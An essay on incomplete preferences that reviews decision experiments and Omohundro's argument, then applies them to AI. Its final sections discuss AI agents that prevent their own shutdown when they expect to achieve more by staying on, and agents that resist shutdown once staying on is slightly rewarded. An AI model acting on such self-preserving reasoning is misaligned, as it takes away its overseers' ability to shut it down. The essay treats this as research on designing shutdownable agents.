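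People seemed to distinguish "I don't know" from indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were very different. Someone who can't rank a gamble against the reference also shouldn't prefer the reference to a gamble that pays more than the first in both cases. Most answers fit this prediction, but this check is less informative because the prediction held just as well when people had reported indifference.

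However, "I don't know how I rank these" may mean that a person has a ranking but hasn't worked it out, which is how de Finetti and Savage explained intervals of prices. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new participants some comparisons in which symbols replaced some of the payoffs and others were written as complicated sums, and 76% said at least once that they didn't know. In one pair, both gambles paid $5 if the word wasn't a verb. If it was, the sums came to $4 for one gamble and $3 for the other. About half the participants said they couldn't rank the two, though anyone who knew the totals would presumably have preferred the $4 one. People give this answer when they lack information about the options, so it isn't always evidence of a gap in their preferences that would remain if they had that information.

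Uncertainty about probabilities explains little of why participants said they couldn't rank some pairs of gambles. Among those who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said so at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave other participants a known probability of 1/3 or 1/2, the share was 37%. They conclude that most gaps in preferences come from imprecise tastes, such as not knowing how much risk one wants to take.

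The main participants also made all the comparisons without the option of reporting indifference or saying they didn't know. These forced choices violated transitivity in 4.0% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the strict preferences participants reported when they could choose from all four answers. The second figure rises to 3.3% if it includes violations involving indifference, so forcing people to choose made them only slightly less consistent.

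When forced to choose, participants contradicted 14% of the strict preferences they had reported in the other part of the experiment. They did this most often for pairs that other participants said they couldn't rank. If every contradiction is a sign of incomplete preferences, 98% of participants had them. But Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that some people may choose somewhat randomly, so the 98% is much weaker evidence than the 39%.

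Cailloux and Destercke also treat reversals as evidence against completeness. In one experiment they describe, 104 people chose between two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean all of it for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. Of these people, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave an answer that implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count this as incompleteness because their definition requires a preference to be stable. But the two ways of asking might instead have produced two different complete rankings.

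### Leaving the choice to chance

Researchers have also inferred gaps in people's preferences from their choices. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people a bet on either of two urns. One held a known number of winning balls, which fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five over 21 decisions. The other always held 100 balls in unknown proportions. Participants could choose either urn, or select "indifferent" and let a fair random device choose for them.

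Someone with a single probability for the unknown urn should leave the choice to the randomizing device at most once. If she thinks the unknown urn gives her a 42% chance of winning, she should choose it when the known urn gives her 40%, and choose the known urn when it gives her 45%. But if her probabilities for the unknown urn run from 33% to 47%, she has no preference when the known urn gives her 35%, 40% or 45%, and she may leave all three choices to the device.

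Cettolin and Riedl ran two variations of the experiment. In one, a guaranteed payment replaced the unknown urn. If people repeatedly chose "indifferent" because they made mistakes when options were close in value, they should have done the same here. In the other, the unknown urn had a higher prize.

| Alternative to the known urn | Participants analysed | Left the choice to chance at least twice |
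|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn, €15 prize | 35 | 48% |
| €7.50 for certain | 40 | 10% |
| Unknown urn, €20 prize | 38 | About 60% |

The control makes ordinary mistakes an unlikely explanation. The higher prize also had the effect expected if participants held a set of probabilities. For someone who values each euro equally, it should move the range of known chances over which they have no preference from 33–47% to about 44–63%, and participants selected "indifferent" significantly more often when the known chance was 55% or 60%. The samples were small, partly because Cettolin and Riedl excluded anyone who made a dominated choice in the first or last decision. This removed 20 of 55 people in the first experiment, though the results were similar when they included everyone.

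People may also choose the coin toss because they like randomising. Their preferences can then still be complete, with the coin toss ranked above both urns. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. Among participants whose earlier choices had suggested gaps in their preferences, about half behaved as if they had gaps, a third behaved as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. About half of all participants had made those earlier choices, so roughly a quarter of the total gave clear evidence of gaps.

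The control experiment also counts somewhat against Nielsen and Rigotti's conclusion about tastes. If many people don't know how much risk they want to take, they should often have trouble choosing between a gamble and a certain payment, but few of Cettolin and Riedl's participants did. This may be because comparing a gamble with a certain payment is easier than comparing two gambles.

Estimates of how many people have incomplete preferences vary widely with the method. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, experiments in the 1980s found that about 10% of people were undecided between a gamble and a certain sum, while in a 2015 experiment 87% said at least once that they were unsure. In a 2021 experiment with headphones, 35% of people chose to pay a small amount to postpone their decision. Choices were more consistent when people could postpone them.

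Some evidence favours completeness. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 laboratory subjects choose several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, typically with more than three cases of indifference. Completeness may therefore be a good approximation for simple, familiar choices even if it isn't exactly true. It is harder to test outside the laboratory, because data on markets and elections often show only how many people chose each option. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show how researchers can sometimes use such data to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and apply their method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

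### The cost of ranking everything

People might leave some options unranked because ranking everything is a lot of work. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million options, which form about 550 billion pairs. It seems unreasonable to require an agent to compare every pair in advance when it will face hardly any of them.

An agent can form complete preferences without comparing every pair of options. If its preferences are transitive, it can sort a hundred options with fewer than 600 comparisons and infer the rest. If it has a formula for scoring options, it needs to compute only a hundred scores. A machine with such a formula can therefore have complete preferences with very little computation. It is harder to find a formula whose rankings the agent or its designer has reason to accept.

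Filling the gaps arbitrarily doesn't solve this problem, and it can make the agent worse off. Suppose the woman with the egg and the album tosses one coin to decide how the album compares with the egg, and another to decide how it compares with the egg less a dollar. She already prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar. The coins have a one-in-four chance of making her prefer the album to the egg, and the egg less a dollar to the album. That would give her a cycle of strict preferences of the kind the waiter can exploit, which she didn't have when she left the gaps open.

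The risk of a cycle grows with the number of gaps. If there are ten versions of the egg, each a dollar worse than the last, the coins can fall in 1,024 ways. Only 11 of these avoid a cycle, one for each place the album can take among the ranked eggs. She can avoid cycles by working out what each new preference implies before she tosses again. For example, once she ranks the album above the best egg, she must rank it above all the others too. With a finite number of options and transitive preferences, this method always produces a complete ranking without cycles, but she has to keep track of her earlier decisions.

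A defender of completeness can reply that real agents cannot be exactly Bayesian anyway. An agent that distinguishes 30 yes-or-no facts about the world must assign probabilities to more than a billion possible states. This difficulty is hardly a reason to reject the laws of probability, just as people's mistakes in long sums are no reason to reject arithmetic. On this view, completeness is part of an ideal that real agents can only approach.

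This answers the complaint about effort well, but it doesn't show that completeness belongs to the ideal. Given more time and the hidden numbers, Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could have worked out the complicated sums. But even with more time, the woman might still have no exchange rate between the egg and the album. The coin tosses also show that an agent can come closer to satisfying completeness but violate transitivity as a result, and so may end up further from the ideal.

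### Omohundro's claim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced machines would maximise expected utility. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by assuming that agents avoid vulnerabilities, instead of starting from axioms. By his argument, an agent that always avoids losing things it values must maximise expected utility. Thornley believes that the idea entered writing on AI safety with this paper.

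According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness. Omohundro treated having no cycles as the same thing as transitivity, and assumed that transitive preferences must rank everything. But someone who is indifferent between philosophy and each of the legal careers has preferences that contain no cycles and still aren't transitive, and the woman with the egg and the album has transitive preferences that don't rank everything.

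Thornley also points out that Omohundro left out the continuity axiom. Omohundro's argument about lotteries simplifies one that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987, but Green assumed completeness and all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms except independence. So Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect advanced machines to fill gaps in their preferences.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

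Researchers can study such questions directly in language models by asking a model about thousands of pairs of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) analyses a model's choices across many scenarios to test whether a consistent utility function can describe its stated preferences. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

If a utility function fits a model's choices, that suggests the model's preferences have some structure. But a utility function can fit even if the preferences have gaps, which are pairs of options that the model neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Suppose that over many trials a model picks the egg over the album 48% of the time and the egg with a dollar over the album 52% of the time, but always picks the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. One would expect this pattern if the model had a gap between the egg and the album.

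A statistician can nevertheless fit these answers with numerical utilities. She can give the egg a utility of 10, the egg with a dollar a utility of 11, and the album a utility that varies randomly around 10.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The album then beats each egg about half the time, and the egg with a dollar always beats the plain egg. She treats the pattern as noise in the album's value, so a good fit doesn't show that the model can compare every pair of options.

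Neither the fit of a utility function nor the decisiveness of a model's choices can show whether its preferences are complete. A model with a gap in its preferences may still give the same answer every time because it has a fixed way of breaking ties. If a more capable model answers more decisively, it could have fewer gaps or just break ties more consistently.

A better test would be to improve each option slightly in turn. Researchers could also let the model answer that two options are equally good or that it can't rank them, as Nielsen and Rigotti let their participants do. Those answers would need to be consistent with how the improvements affect the model's choices, since a model may have learned to say "I can't compare these" from human writing even if its preferences are complete.

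### Agents designed to have gaps

Some researchers want to give artificial agents incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the aim as an agent that people can turn off safely, that neither blocks nor triggers the shutdown mechanism, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. It models the agent's choice as an ordinary action paired with a decision about whether to shut down. One condition is that the agent's preferences over actions and its preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other.

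In 2024, Thornley proved a result that shows why the aim is hard to achieve, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out its conditions. The result concerns an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent others from pressing it. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and it plans by backward induction. Under these and some further conditions, it acts on its preferences between the lotteries that its actions produce. It prevents shutdown if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and causes shutdown if it expects to do better by being off.

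A gap in an agent's preferences could remove its motive to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose an agent has no preference between shutting down now and continuing to work, even if either option gets slightly better. By the unanimity rule, it then has no strict preference for preventing the shutdown, though the Maximization Rule still permits it to do so. A designer who relies on gaps must therefore also control how the agent chooses when it has no preference between its options.

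Thornley and several co-authors have trained agents that are meant to have such gaps in their preferences. An agent that shuts down in half of its trials might instead be indifferent between shutting down and staying on, in which case a small reward for staying on would make it resist shutdown. Its designers therefore also need the sweetening test to tell a gap from indifference.

### Pressure towards complete preferences

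Even if designers can create gaps in a system's preferences, useful systems may tend to lose them. Developers often train a system with a reward, a single number for each result. A system that learned to maximise its reward would have complete preferences over everything the reward measures.

Users also want a system to make consistent trade-offs. Suppose an assistant that books flights pays $50 to save an hour on one trip and refuses to pay $40 to save an hour on another. It could have saved an hour for $10 less by paying only on the second trip. A developer who notices this has a reason to give the assistant a fixed exchange rate between time and money. An assistant that plans all its bookings together may adopt one without changing its preferences, as in the earlier example of the two menus.

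These are good reasons to expect complete preferences over things that a system often trades off and that its developers can measure, but weaker reasons to expect them elsewhere. A reward ranks only the results it covers, and a trained system may not end up caring about the reward itself. The booking assistant's developer has a commercial reason to settle what an hour is worth, but may have none to make the assistant prefer staying on to being shut down.
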